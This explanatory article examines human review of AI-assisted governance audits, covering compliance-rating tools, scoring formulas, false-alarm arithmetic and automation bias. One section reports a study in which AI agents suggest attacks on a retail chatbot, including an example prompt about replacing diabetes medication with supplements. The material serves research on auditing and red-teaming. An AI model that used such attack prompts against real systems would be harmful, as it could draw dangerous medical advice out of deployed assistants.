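# Human review of AI-assisted governance audits, and whether their recommendations are enforced

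## What an AI-assisted governance audit is and why its output is advice

A governance audit checks how an organisation controls its systems and decisions. The auditor compares a law, a standard or the organisation's own policy with the roles, records and safeguards actually in place. For example, a hospital might want to know whether staff open only the files of patients they are treating, and a bank might want to know whether anyone tests its lending software for bias. In an AI-assisted governance audit, software does part of this comparison, often using a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tool gathers evidence, compares it with the requirements and produces a list of problems, a score or proposed fixes, but it usually has no power to make anyone act on them.

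The vocabulary comes from ordinary auditing, where in-house auditors follow the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). The standards define a finding as a determination that a gap exists between the criteria (the desired state of affairs) and the condition (the actual one). A recommendation is a proposed fix for a finding. Both are advisory, meaning they take effect only if someone with authority acts on them. Auditors use the phrase "advisory services" in a different sense, for consulting work that carries no formal assurance. The findings of a full assurance audit are no more binding on managers than a consultant's suggestions.

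### A tool that warns and an owner who decides

*Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2026) describes Governance AI, an assistant that helps a company decide who may use which of its data. It is part of a larger system that lets employees ask questions about company data in a chat window. An internal marketplace lists the company's datasets, each with an owner and a "data contract" that sets out its terms of use.

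In one demonstration, an employee asks who the company's top customers are. The chat agent searches the marketplace, finds the customer dataset and sees that the employee has no access to it. It infers a purpose from the question and files an access request. Governance AI passes the relevant contracts and policies to a GPT model, with standing instructions that impose a structured review, and returns warnings, for instance that the stated purpose may breach the rules on personal data. The dataset's owner receives the warnings and approves or refuses the request, and the marketplace records the decision. The agent cannot proceed until the owner approves. Tonnarelli and colleagues class the assistant as "limited risk" under the EU's AI Act, which means the company must tell owners that an AI system wrote the warnings.

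Other parts of the same system act without human review. The demonstration treats support tickets as non-sensitive, so the marketplace grants a request for them immediately and only logs it. In another scenario, an employee who already has access to the customer data asks for a file of top customers for a luxury email campaign. The system checks the purpose with Governance AI's help, finds that the contract does not allow it, and blocks the query before it runs. Here the same model's judgement is enforced rather than treated as advice, because the company has authorised the software to act on it.

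Potential buyers of such a tool disagree about how far companies should go in that direction. Tonnarelli and colleagues surveyed 16 practitioners and researchers after a demonstration, and some respondents warned against letting language models make any security decisions. These are first impressions, because the respondents had watched the system but not used it. Tonnarelli and colleagues conclude that accountability must stay under human oversight.

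Governance AI checks single requests as they arrive, so an auditor would probably call it a control (a standing measure that management runs to contain a risk) rather than an audit. Like audit tools, though, it uses a model to compare evidence with a written rule and produce a finding.

### From evidence to enforcement

A full audit has more steps, and people do most of them. Suppose a bank's policy requires a yearly bias test for each of its 40 credit-scoring models, and the bank's auditors use an AI tool to check whether the tests were done.

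| Step | What happens at the bank | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | The tool collects the list of models and the test files | Audit tool, on an auditor's instructions |
| Finding | It reports that four models have no test on file | Audit tool |
| Score | It puts compliance at 90 percent, or 36 models out of 40 | Audit tool |
| Human review | An auditor locates one missing test in another folder, strikes out that finding and confirms the other three | Auditor |
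| Recommendation | The audit report proposes testing the three models within 60 days | Auditor, perhaps from the tool's draft |
| Remediation decision | The head of lending orders tests for two models and signs a decision to leave the third, which the bank will soon retire | Manager |
| Closure check | An auditor opens the two new test reports and confirms that they cover the right models | Auditor |
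| Enforcement | If the tests never arrive, the board gives the head of lending an order, or a regulator fines the bank | Board or regulator; sometimes a court or a customer |

The 90 percent is a compliance score, a single number or grade that summarises many checks. Human review means a person's examination of the tool's output, with the power to accept, change or reject it, so an auditor who could only forward the list of four models would not be reviewing it. Remediation means correcting the problem, and the head of lending is the remediation owner, the named person responsible for deciding on the fix and completing it. The signed decision to leave the third model untested is a risk acceptance. A closure check tests whether a fix exists and works, and someone other than the remediation owner has to do it, because the owner would otherwise be checking their own work.

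The IIA's rules set out much the same process. Auditors must compare existing conditions with the criteria, judge how significant each gap is and look for its root cause with management. Their final report must name the people responsible for addressing the findings and give a date for each action, and the auditors must later confirm that management did what it promised. Software changes the start of this process most. The IIA notes that it can let auditors test every record instead of a sample, and a tool that reads all 40 files will tend to produce more findings than a person who reads five, each of which still needs a reviewer and an owner.

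### Why the output is advice

Audit output is advisory because the tool has no authority, auditors must stay independent of the work they check, and findings can be wrong.

The simplest reason the output is advice is that software lacks authority. The law and a company's own rules give particular people, not software, the power to spend money, withdraw a product or discipline staff. Human auditors mostly lack these powers too. The IIA makes management responsible for implementing the actions that address a finding, even when auditors and managers have worked out those actions together. A company can lend a tool some of its authority, as the blocked email campaign illustrates, but that authority still belongs to the company, which can take it back by changing a setting.

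An auditor who orders or carries out a fix will eventually have to audit it, and people are poor critics of their own work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets the rules for audits of American government programmes, divides this problem into two threats to independence. GAO's *Independence* describes a "self-review threat", in which auditors fail to judge their own earlier services properly, and a "management participation threat", in which auditors who have taken on the role of management lose their objectivity about it. Drafting management's plan for correcting the problems an audit found is enough to create the participation threat. Deciding which recommendations to implement is a management responsibility, and GAO holds that no safeguard can make up for an auditor taking on such responsibilities. The IIA presumes that auditors lack objectivity about any activity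 they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. GAO has since updated its rules, but the letter introducing its *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) lists the main changes under quality management and financial audits, and mentions none to independence.

These rules are written for auditors and audit organisations, but they also affect how the tools can be used. GAO treats a service as a management responsibility if it is meant to be management's primary basis for decisions that matter to the audit. An audit firm could easily breach the rules by supplying a client with a scoring tool and then auditing the decisions the client based on the scores. GAO also lists reviewing and approving changes to employees' data access as an example of work that makes an external auditor lose its independence, and Governance AI does something very close to this when it blocks a query.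 A company that runs the tool for itself has no such conflict, because running controls is management's job, but it needs someone else to audit the tool.

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who run the technical tests themselves may lack the critical distance to judge how rigorous those tests were. They prefer that the audited company do the testing and that the auditor verify the evidence against fixed criteria, though they concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. They are members of BABL AI, an audit firm that has done such work under New York City's law on hiring software. Their preference may suit a firm's finances as well as its independence, since verification is cheaper on large jobs.

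Another reason to treat the output as advice is that it can be wrong. In a test reported in *Automating Data Governance with Generative AI* (Dietz, Wider and Harrer, 2025), Governance AI flagged every critical case in which human experts had raised concerns, and issued 3.6 times as many warnings as the experts did. On further review, 80 percent of the warnings proved accurate. The warnings are useful, but an owner who obeyed every one would refuse or restrict some requests for no good reason. A human reviewer helps only by checking the output carefully. Automation bias makes this harder, because people tend to accept an automated result without enough scrutiny or to miss what the automation did not flag.

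A perfectly accurate tool would remove the argument from error, and with it much of the reason to review individual findings. The other two arguments would still apply. The tool would still have no authority to shut down a lending product, and an audit firm that ordered the shutdown still couldn't properly audit it afterwards. A correct finding also doesn't determine what to do about it. Two sensible managers could accept the same finding about the three untested models and choose different fixes. The IIA expects auditors to discuss with management whether a recommendation is feasible, what its costs and benefits would be, and how much risk the organisation is willing to tolerate.

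### Voluntary fixes and enforced ones

Many recommendations don't need to be enforced. The head of lending reads the report, agrees with it and orders the tests. Such a fix is voluntary if a manager who refused would have faced no serious consequences. Enforcement means that someone with authority, inside or outside the organisation, imposes serious consequences for ignoring a finding or makes it impossible to ignore.

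Inside an organization, enforcement comes from a more senior manager or from the board. The IIA requires the head of internal audit to give the board the facts when a disagreement with senior management about findings may hamper the audit function's work, so that the board can consider whether to intervene. The board may decide not to, because it is responsible for the same budget as the managers and can conclude that a fix costs more than it is worth. Blocking an employee's query is also internal enforcement, and it is unusually strict because the employee cannot contest the block.

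Outside enforcement comes from bodies whose budgets are separate from the organisation's. A regulator can impose a fine, a court can issue an order, and a customer can cancel a contract. A law can also influence how an organisation responds to an audit, without dictating the fix, by imposing an implement-or-explain duty. The organisation must then carry out the auditor's recommendation or state publicly why it has not. The EU's Digital Services Act places such a duty on the largest online platforms.

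Researchers who study AI audits tend to regard this last step as the most important. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, made for the sake of accountability. On this view, an evaluation that plays no part in any consequential judgement about the system is not an audit. The paper covers 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, as well as audits by regulators, journalists, law firms, consultancies and civil society groups, and concludes that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Results such as a product recall, a redesign or a change in company policy were fairly uncommon.

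That is weaker evidence about in-house audits than it may seem, because the academic part of the sample consists of conference papers. Outside researchers commonly have no contract with the company they study, no right to its data and no agreed way to feed their findings into its decisions. A bank's own auditors have all of these, but their recommendations can still go unimplemented. IIA-Australia's *Audit Action Close Out* (2025), a factsheet for the profession, warns that the effort and cost of an audit are wasted if nobody deals with the resulting actions in time.

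Lam and colleagues argue that secrecy weakens audits. Many auditors publish neither their results nor their procedures, often because the client's confidentiality agreement forbids it. Outsiders then have nothing to act on, and auditing becomes "toothless", because neither public pressure nor a regulator gives the audited organisation a reason to change. Lam and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of at least part of the result, though they do not claim that disclosure is enough on its own. They also argue that secrecy about procedures leads to what the accounting scholar Michael Power calls the "regress of mistrust", in which people's doubts shift from the organisation to its auditors, who then need auditing themselves. If an AI tool drafts the findings, it needs auditing too.

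## How audit tools produce findings and compliance scores

Some audit tools use a language model to read what people have written about a system, so their findings depend on whether those documents are true. Others test the system itself and compare the results with fixed thresholds, which someone must first set by turning a vague legal phrase into a number.

### Rating documents against a legal article

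In the simplest design, a language model reads a piece of documentation and the text of one legal article, rates how likely it is that the system described complies, and writes a short justification. People decide which documents to include, which article applies, how to word the rating scale, and how low a rating must be to count as a finding.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models assess compliance with five articles of the EU's AI Act. The articles apply to high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, and cover risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Companies have a reason to automate these assessments, since one can take two and a half days and cost €7,500, according to estimates cited in the paper.

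Little real documentation of this kind is public, so the team had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards some breach. Three legal experts, drawn from a team of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, then rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The experts also rated how plausible the excerpts were as real company documents, giving a median score of 4 out of 5.

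The experts often disagreed about compliance. The team measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The experts' alpha was 0.651, so they disagreed about 35 percent as much as chance would predict. Marino and colleagues call this agreement moderate and too low to support strong conclusions. One of the six experts tended to rate harshly and another leniently, and without those two alpha rises to 0.786. On one credit-scoring excerpt about risk management, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5.

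Ten models then rated the same excerpts, and the team used weighted kappa to compare each model's ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings. Like alpha, weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it compares two sets of ratings, and the version used here weights each disagreement by the square of its size. If the experts' median is 5, a rating of 1 counts as 16 times as much disagreement as a rating of 4. Kappa ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts.

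These results don't show that Gemini agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other. The figures are different statistics, and Gemini was compared with the experts' median rating, which is easier to match than any one expert's rating. The median of 1, 5 and 5 is 5, for example, so the dissenting expert's rating doesn't affect the comparison. The median also can't be treated as the correct answer on compliance, because courts had not yet interpreted the Act when the experts did their rating.

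For an auditor, the direction of a model's errors probably matters more than its kappa. o3 mini rated 54.2 percent of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7 percent below it. A tool that is too lenient misses findings, and a reviewer who sees only the findings it raises cannot tell that any are missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro erred slightly in the other direction. When the team told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be "harsh" and "critical", it became less lenient but did worse on all three of the other measures of agreement.

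All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models do well on a related task, answering questions about the Act. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, report a competition in which eight systems answered 110 questions, most written by experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a simple search over the text of the Act, met every marking criterion on about 89 percent of the questions. Only two of the five assistants built for regulatory work beat all three off-the-shelf systems overall.

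Every system found the right article more often than the right paragraph. GPT-5.5 succeeded 98.5 percent of the time for articles and 90.5 percent for paragraphs. This difference matters because an audit finding should identify the exact requirement the organisation failed to meet. Answering questions about a law is also easier than judging a company's evidence against it, so the 89 percent figure does not measure accuracy in audits. The competition used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July with new deadlines and prohibitions, and a tool that still used the old text would produce out-of-date findings until someone noticed.

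Small tests can make such tools look better than they are. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes an agent that scores a text from 0 to 1 against thirteen Canadian, Quebec and international legal instruments, and flags anything at or below 0.80. It classified all 15 test texts correctly, but a perfect result on so few texts is compatible with a true accuracy of 80 percent. The researchers warn against reading the result as realistic accuracy. The non-compliant texts were blunt (in one, a fictional government threatens cyberattacks and the release of diplomats' personal data), and none of the 15 texts was borderline.

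The agent's scoring model also gets the same short summary of three passages for every text, whatever its subject, even though the designers split the thirteen legal instruments into 847 passages. When a text fails, the agent rewrites it up to three times, rescores it, and calls for a human only if it still fails. This might be a sensible way to edit a draft policy, but it would be dangerous in an audit because the rewrite could improve the description of a practice without changing the practice.

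### Comparing one system with many policies

A company that sells software in several countries has to satisfy several laws at once. PASTA, a tool that Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *PASTA*, designed for small teams without lawyers, compares one description of a system with many policies. It works in five steps:

1. A developer fills in a form with 23 sections, called a model card, on matters such as the system's purpose, its data, its known risks and the human oversight it receives. This took an average of 28 minutes in a trial with 12 practitioners.
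2. The software splits each policy into articles and numbered paragraphs. The five policies in the test were the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, a California privacy law, Colorado's AI law and a proposed Canadian AI law.
3. A language model rates how relevant each section of the form is to each article, and the tool skips the irrelevant pairs. The developer's contact details, for instance, have no bearing on an article about risk assessment. This step cut 4,907 pairs to 2,204. A person can check the pairs whose relevance is uncertain.
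4. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rates each remaining pair from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (critical violation) and gives a reason.
5. The tool turns the ratings into a colour-coded grid, written summaries, and a table of problems with suggested fixes.

A full run costs about $3 and takes less than two minutes. Yang and colleagues also looked at ten commercial governance platforms, whose published prices ran from $799 a month to well over $100,000 a year. On several, customers must fill in a separate questionnaire for each law.

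To check PASTA's accuracy, three lawyers rated 324 pairs of form sections and legal articles. Agreement among the lawyers was again moderate, at 0.594 on a scale where 1 is perfect. PASTA's violation ratings fell within one point of the lawyers' median 94 percent of the time, but much of this close agreement came from pairs with little or nothing wrong. The rank correlation is a better guide, as it measures whether PASTA and the lawyers put the pairs in the same order of severity. It was 0.626, which indicates a clear relationship with many exceptions.

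The exceptions matter because PASTA tended to underrate the violations that the lawyers considered severe. This is incautious in an audit, where the worst problems most need attention, although Yang and colleagues describe the pattern as conservative and say it reflects caution. Because the test used the sections of each form that PASTA had rated worst, it also provides little evidence about problems in sections that PASTA rated as clean.

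People's judgement enters PASTA mainly through the form that developers fill in. PASTA does not examine the system itself, so it cannot check a developer's statement that, for example, a trained employee reviews every decision. However, this design lets a team use PASTA before the system exists, when changes are easy to make.

### Running checks on the system itself

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) turn parts of the AI Act into 43 pass-or-fail checks. Software runs these on a system's records and behaviour, using inputs such as logs, version histories and test results. The checks run before each release, at the point of release and while the system is in use. Each check leaves a record linked to the article of the Act it concerns, and a failed check can block the release.

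Some checks are simple enough to run without a language model. For example, if a chatbot draws its answers from a collection of documents, the software can take a digital fingerprint of that collection when the company assesses the chatbot's risks. The check fails if the fingerprint later changes and nobody has repeated the assessment.

Other requirements are too vague to check directly. The Act asks for "appropriate levels" of robustness, for example, but gives no number. Paul and Nandy have the company set one with a formula:

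threshold = the larger of (floor) and (claimed level − tolerated drop)

The claimed level is what the company's own documentation promises, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or technical standard. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot resists 95 percent of attacks. If the company tolerates a drop of 4 points and accepts a floor of 90 percent, the threshold is 91 percent, and a chatbot that resists 89 percent fails. If the company raised the tolerated drop to 10 points, the threshold would fall only to 90 percent, because it cannot go below the floor.

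The software tests for bias in a similar way. It sends the same request many times, changing only a detail that implies the user's age, income, region or gender. It then tests whether any of eight features of the answers shifts, such as the strength of a recommendation or the amount of hedging.

In this design, people make most of their judgements before the software runs. They have to decide whether the system is high-risk, and then choose the thresholds, the attacks and the eight features. Paul and Nandy require the company to record each threshold and measure next to the result it affects, so that an outside assessor can dispute the choice. This is an advantage over a language model's rating, where comparable choices may be hidden in the wording of a prompt. People also examine the failed checks at the end.

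The two researchers compared their software's checks with manual expert audits of two company systems. The software reproduced all eight of the experts' findings about an advisory chatbot and all four about a generator of marketing text. Among the chatbot findings were that staff reviewed only 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, and that the company kept rebuilding its document collection without a new risk assessment while the rate of made-up answers rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percent.

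The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours. The software automated most of the evidence gathering and cut the total to 18 hours, 14 of which were human review of the failed checks. A manager who wanted further savings would likely try to cut those 14 hours, but they are also the main opportunity to catch a wrong result.

The comparison covers only two systems, and the hours are for the chatbot alone. It uses the manual audit as the benchmark, so it would not reveal a problem that both methods missed. It counts only confirmed findings, leaving out any failed checks that reviewers dismissed, so it does not establish a false-alarm rate. The checks rest on Paul and Nandy's reading of the Act, which they accept others could reasonably dispute. The checks cover none of the organisational duties, such as keeping a quality management system or registering a high-risk system with the authorities.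 A company could pass all 43 checks and still break the law, and Paul and Nandy warn of "misplaced confidence" in a passing result.

### Turning checks into a score

Managers rarely want to read 43 results, so many tools combine them into a compliance score. The usual method is a weighted average:

S = sum(wᵢ × cᵢ) / sum(wᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the result of check i, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and wᵢ is the weight someone gave that check.

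Suppose a company passes 23 of 25 equally weighted checks, for a score of 92 percent. It fails the checks on human oversight and risk management because nobody there can step in when the system goes wrong, and the company hasn't worked out how that might happen. Most people would still take 92 percent for a good result, and the score would be the same if the two failures were missing dates on forms.

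Weights can help. If the company gives those two checks a weight of 5 each and leaves the others at 1, its score drops from 92 to 70 percent (23/33). Another option is a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and then takes a root. A single zero makes the score zero, so this company would score 0. Virgolin and colleagues used a geometric mean to rank the assistants in their competition, reasoning that one serious weakness can make an assistant unusable.

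A score also depends on which checks someone chose to run. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard used at the bank BNP Paribas, where staff who approve language models are often not engineers. Its main gauge, the "Trust Factor", is a weighted average of test results for cyber resilience (weight 0.35), toxicity (0.25), privacy (0.20) and robustness (0.20). If a run leaves one of these out, the dashboard rescales the remaining weights.

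Suppose a model scores 0.90 on three of the four and 0.30 on cyber resilience. Its Trust Factor is 69 out of 100. If nobody runs the cyber resilience tests, its Trust Factor is 90. The dashboard's top band starts at 70, so skipping those tests moves the model into the top band.

Quériaux and colleagues say that the gauge is a guide to the results, not a verdict, and that the boundaries between bands are policy choices. The dashboard lets a reviewer open any score and see the tests and answers behind it. This feature came from experience at the bank, where someone once had to search a 209-line log for ten responses to tell a reviewer which tests lay behind a score of 0.50. However, the researchers found that grouping the results by requirement still hides how much the tests covered.

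### False alarms and missed deficiencies

The examples so far have assumed that every check is correct. Now suppose that an organisation has 200 controls, 20 of them deficient, and that its audit tool flags 85 percent of the deficient controls but also 10 percent of the sound ones.

| | Flagged by the tool | Passed by the tool | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deficient controls | 17 | 3 | 20 |
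| Sound controls | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 35 | 165 | 200 |

The tool raises 35 flags, and only 17 of them identify real deficiencies. Sound controls outnumber deficient ones nine to one, so even a low rate of false alarms produces a lot of them. In a better-run organisation, a larger share of the flags would be false. With only 4 deficient controls among the 200, the same tool would raise about 23 flags, and about 3 would be real.

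A reviewer who examined all 35 flags and made no mistakes would reject the 18 false alarms and confirm the 17 real deficiencies. The other 3 real deficiencies are among the 165 controls that the tool passed, so a reviewer who reads only the flags will miss them. Real reviewers also make mistakes, and frequent false alarms may lead them to ignore the tool.

Before the review, the tool rates 165 of 200 controls as sound, or 82.5 percent. After it, the figure is 183, or 91.5 percent. The true figure is 90 percent. Even a flawless review of the flags changes the score from too low to slightly too high, because it removes the false alarms but doesn't catch the deficiencies the tool missed.

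Reviewers could find the three deficient controls that the tool missed by examining controls it passed, but a random sample of 30 from the 165 has only about a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them. The organisation could also make the tool more sensitive. If that raised detection to 95 percent and false alarms to 25 percent, the tool would miss only one deficient control, but reviewers would have 64 flags to examine instead of 35.

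### Accurate scores for the wrong thing

Even a tool that made no errors could give a misleading score, because the requirement it checks may not capture what people care about. The clearest evidence is a comparison with forensic science, where the audits were conventional laboratory studies rather than AI-assisted ones.

American crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA samples that may contain material from several people. The software calculates how strongly the evidence supports the claim that a particular person contributed to the sample. A laboratory has to test the software before using it in criminal cases, and a standard called ASB 018 lists what the test must include. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard with more than 280 pages of audit reports from five laboratory audits of the widely used program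 STRmix.

All five audits could be interpreted as compliant if the requirements were read as permissively as their wording allowed. An audit tool that applied this reading would correctly score each at 100 percent. But according to the standard and its factsheet, such an audit is mainly meant to establish which kinds of DNA sample the software can handle reliably. None of the five used the failures it observed to set such limits. One report described false positives, results that wrongly linked a person to a sample, as "not a failure of STRmix".

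Some of the audits also tested the software under easier conditions than real casework. In real cases, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample and enter that number into the software, and the estimate is often wrong. Two laboratories entered the true number instead. In one New York audit that did use analysts' estimates, the analysts guessed too low on 25 of 40 five-person samples.

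Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording of the standard. The standard calls for laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, which they can do without measuring much. The consequences can be serious, because laboratories cite compliance with the standard when they ask judges to admit the results as evidence. The study does not establish how common the problem is. Its five reports are a small share of the roughly 100 that probably exist, and only one of the five claims to follow ASB 018, while three predate it. It does show that an audit can satisfy the text of a standard and miss its purpose, and a tool that compares documents with that text will reproduce the failure.

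A tool can also use an unsuitable method. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the research group World Privacy Forum, reviewed AI governance tools that governments and international bodies had published or promoted. More than 38 percent of them mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers had shown to be problematic. The report's case studies cover SHAP and LIME, two methods for estimating which inputs led an AI system to a particular output, and the American "four-fifths rule".

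The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 guidelines on hiring. If an employer selects one group at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most successful group, regulators generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 male applicants and 4,100 of 10,000 equally qualified women. The ratio of the two hiring rates is 0.82, so the employer passes, although women received 900 fewer jobs. The chair of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law said in 2023 that the rule is only an initial check, and that smaller differences can also count as disparate impact.

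Software developers have nonetheless coded the 80 percent threshold into fairness tools, including some for use outside hiring and outside the United States. Such a tool can calculate the ratio perfectly and still give what Kaye and Dixon call a "false sense of confidence". Their 38 percent figure should be read with some care because it includes tools that merely mention a doubtful measure, and their research ended in October 2023. They cite Chile's public procurement rules as an attempt to deal with the problem. Under those rules, the government body buying an AI system, rather than the vendor, is supposed to decide which fairness measures are appropriate.

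## How people respond to automated findings: over-trust and neglect

A reviewer can trust an automated finding too much or too little. Trusting it too much is called automation bias, which covers two kinds of error. In the bank example, the tool reported four bias tests missing, but one was in another folder. An auditor who confirmed all four findings would have accepted a wrong flag, which psychologists call an error of commission. Suppose the tool had also passed a fifth model because its test file existed, though the file was blank. An auditor who didn't open the file because the tool hadn't flagged it would have made an error of omission.

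The opposite error is neglect, in which an auditor does nothing about a correct flag. One cause is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement that can persist despite clear evidence that the software is more accurate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposing tendencies that both lead to worse decisions, because people follow advice either too often or too seldom. Neglect can also have practical causes, such as a tight budget.

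Measuring over-trust and neglect separately helps, because reducing one can worsen the other. If the bank warns its auditors that the tool is often wrong, they should reject more false alarms, but they will probably dismiss more real problems too.

### Auditing a chatbot with and without AI help

The most direct evidence about AI-assisted auditing comes from *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026). Park, Barreto and colleagues built Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, a system in which AI agents help a person look for failures in a chatbot that recommends products to shoppers. In this kind of audit, called red-teaming, the auditor plays an attacker. Red-teaming tests how one AI system behaves, so it is not a governance audit, but in both a person has to review software's findings and sign a report.

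Three agents help the auditor. The Scenario Generator suggests messages that might make the chatbot misbehave, such as a question about which supplements could replace a mother's blood sugar medication. The auditor can send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. When the conversation ends, the Detector reads the transcript and reports any failure it finds, with a type (such as safety, privacy or bias) and a risk level. The auditor confirms or dismisses each reported failure. The Report Generator then drafts a few sentences for the auditor to edit and submit.

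The auditors were 71 students on one course at an American university, and most had never done red-teaming. Each spent 12 minutes auditing the chatbot without AI help and 12 minutes with all three agents. About half used the agents first, so that practice would not favour either condition.

With the agents' help, the average student's attacks succeeded in 14.2 percent of messages, up from 4.0 percent without it. The whole group had 11 successes in 248 messages without the agents and 51 in 310 with them. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no success in either condition. The average student also tried more kinds of attack with help (3.3 instead of 2.5), although the group as a whole had already tried every kind without it.

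Twenty-one students sent none of the suggested attacks, 33 sent only those, and 17 mixed them with their own. Some found that the suggestions gave them ideas, while six said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking. One of the six began writing messages in the AI's style.

Students were much less independent when judging the results. The Detector flagged 275 of the 310 assisted messages. Students recorded the same type of failure as the Detector on 264 of these, and also the same severity on 222. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. The median report was 52 words long with the agents and 16 without them, so the records looked more thorough, but one student said of the assisted work, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Students also rated 43 percent of assisted messages High or Critical, against 14 percent of unassisted messages.

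### Why agreement does not prove over-trust

It is tempting to read those figures as rubber-stamping, and some of it probably was. But the agreement rate can't show how much, because nobody independently established which of the Detector's flags were correct. Here are two imaginary groups of auditors, both of which match the Detector on 264 flags out of 275:

| | Accurate tool, careful auditors | Poor tool, careless auditors |
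| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct flags | 265 | 165 |
| Correct flags accepted | 263 | 165 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 110 |
| Wrong flags accepted | 1 | 99 |
| Total accepted | 264 | 264 |

The careful auditors accept 10 percent of the wrong flags and the careless ones accept 90 percent, yet both groups agree with the tool 96 percent of the time. To measure over-trust, a researcher has to know when the tool is wrong and count how often people accept it anyway. Measuring neglect likewise requires knowing when the tool is right.

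One student said that the Detector repeatedly caught safety failures they would have missed, and another said that it "wanted to over report". It flagged 89 percent of messages, which suggests over-reporting.

In their final verdicts, the students counted only 51 of the 310 assisted messages as successful attacks, so they judged at least 224 of the flagged messages to be unsuccessful attacks. It seems that many students disagreed with the Detector about whether the chatbot had failed, but left its label for the type of failure in place. If so, they trusted its verdicts less than the 96 percent figure implies. The labels could still mislead anyone who later counted them as confirmed failures.

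The severity ratings are hard to interpret for a different reason. Attacks that the AI suggested may have provoked worse answers from the chatbot, which would justify more High and Critical ratings. All three agents were also switched on together, so the experiment can't isolate the Detector's influence.

Even the rise in successful attacks, from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, has this weakness. The students decided what counted as a success, and in the assisted condition they could see the Detector's assessment while deciding. Some of the rise could therefore come from a looser standard of success rather than better attacks. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition they came from.

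### What practitioners want to know before acting

Park and colleagues also showed the students' reports to four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail. Each spent about an hour trying the tool, exploring a dashboard of the results, and explaining what they would need before acting on a finding.

They disagreed about where to start. One looked at severity first and frequency second. Another started with the most common type of failure and asked whether the model was at fault or the company had left out a filter it should have put around the model. A third said her team would escalate privacy, fairness and policy problems no matter how rare they were. A tool that exaggerated severity would badly distort the first person's priorities but might hardly affect the third's.

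Besides the failures the audit had found, the practitioners asked about the audit itself. They wanted to know what it had covered and who had taken part, since ten failures in twelve attempts mean something different from ten in a thousand. They also wanted to replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix, to see whether it still worked. In a governance audit, this would be a closure check, which is impossible if the record contains only a polished summary of what went wrong.

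The four practitioners also asked when someone had last updated the agents' attack strategies and whether the suggested attacks were becoming repetitive. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," one said. A model that audits another model may share its blind spots, which is especially relevant here because the agents and the chatbot they tested all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. Four people from one industry are too few to establish what practitioners in general need, but a reviewer in a bank or hospital could reasonably ask the same questions.

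### Correct flags that auditors leave alone

Reviewers may also neglect correct findings. *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023) tested whether auditors follow up a correct warning of possible fraud. The experiment used charts and a financial audit, so it is only indirect evidence about AI, but its participants were 173 practising auditors in the Netherlands with an average of 4.5 years' experience.

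The auditors examined the sales of a fictitious company. Sales were growing in line with the company's budget, industry and related accounts, but measures such as the number of customers and employees had fallen sharply. This combination is a known warning sign of invented sales, although a company can sell more with fewer customers and staff. One of five charts showed the mismatch.

The researchers randomly varied what the auditors knew about the charts' origin. One group helped develop the charts by writing down what data they would use and where they would get it, then building one of the charts, which did not reveal the mismatch. Another group learned only that a colleague called Sam had made the charts. A further group also received a memo from Sam listing the hours spent choosing, collecting and checking the data. All of these auditors then worked from the same five charts. To give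 the auditors a reason not to follow up the warning, the researchers told everyone that the work was about to go over budget and that a deadline was close.

| What the auditor had | Asked for more testing | Raised the warning with the client or the audit manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charts they had helped to develop | 54% | 37% |
| Charts inherited from Sam | 26% | 21% |
| Charts inherited from Sam, with the memo | 34% | 47% |

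Auditors who inherited the charts were about half as likely to ask for more testing as those who had helped develop them. The gap in the right-hand column is in the same direction but is only marginally significant. The groups were small, with about 35 auditors in each of the first two and 70 in the memo group, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

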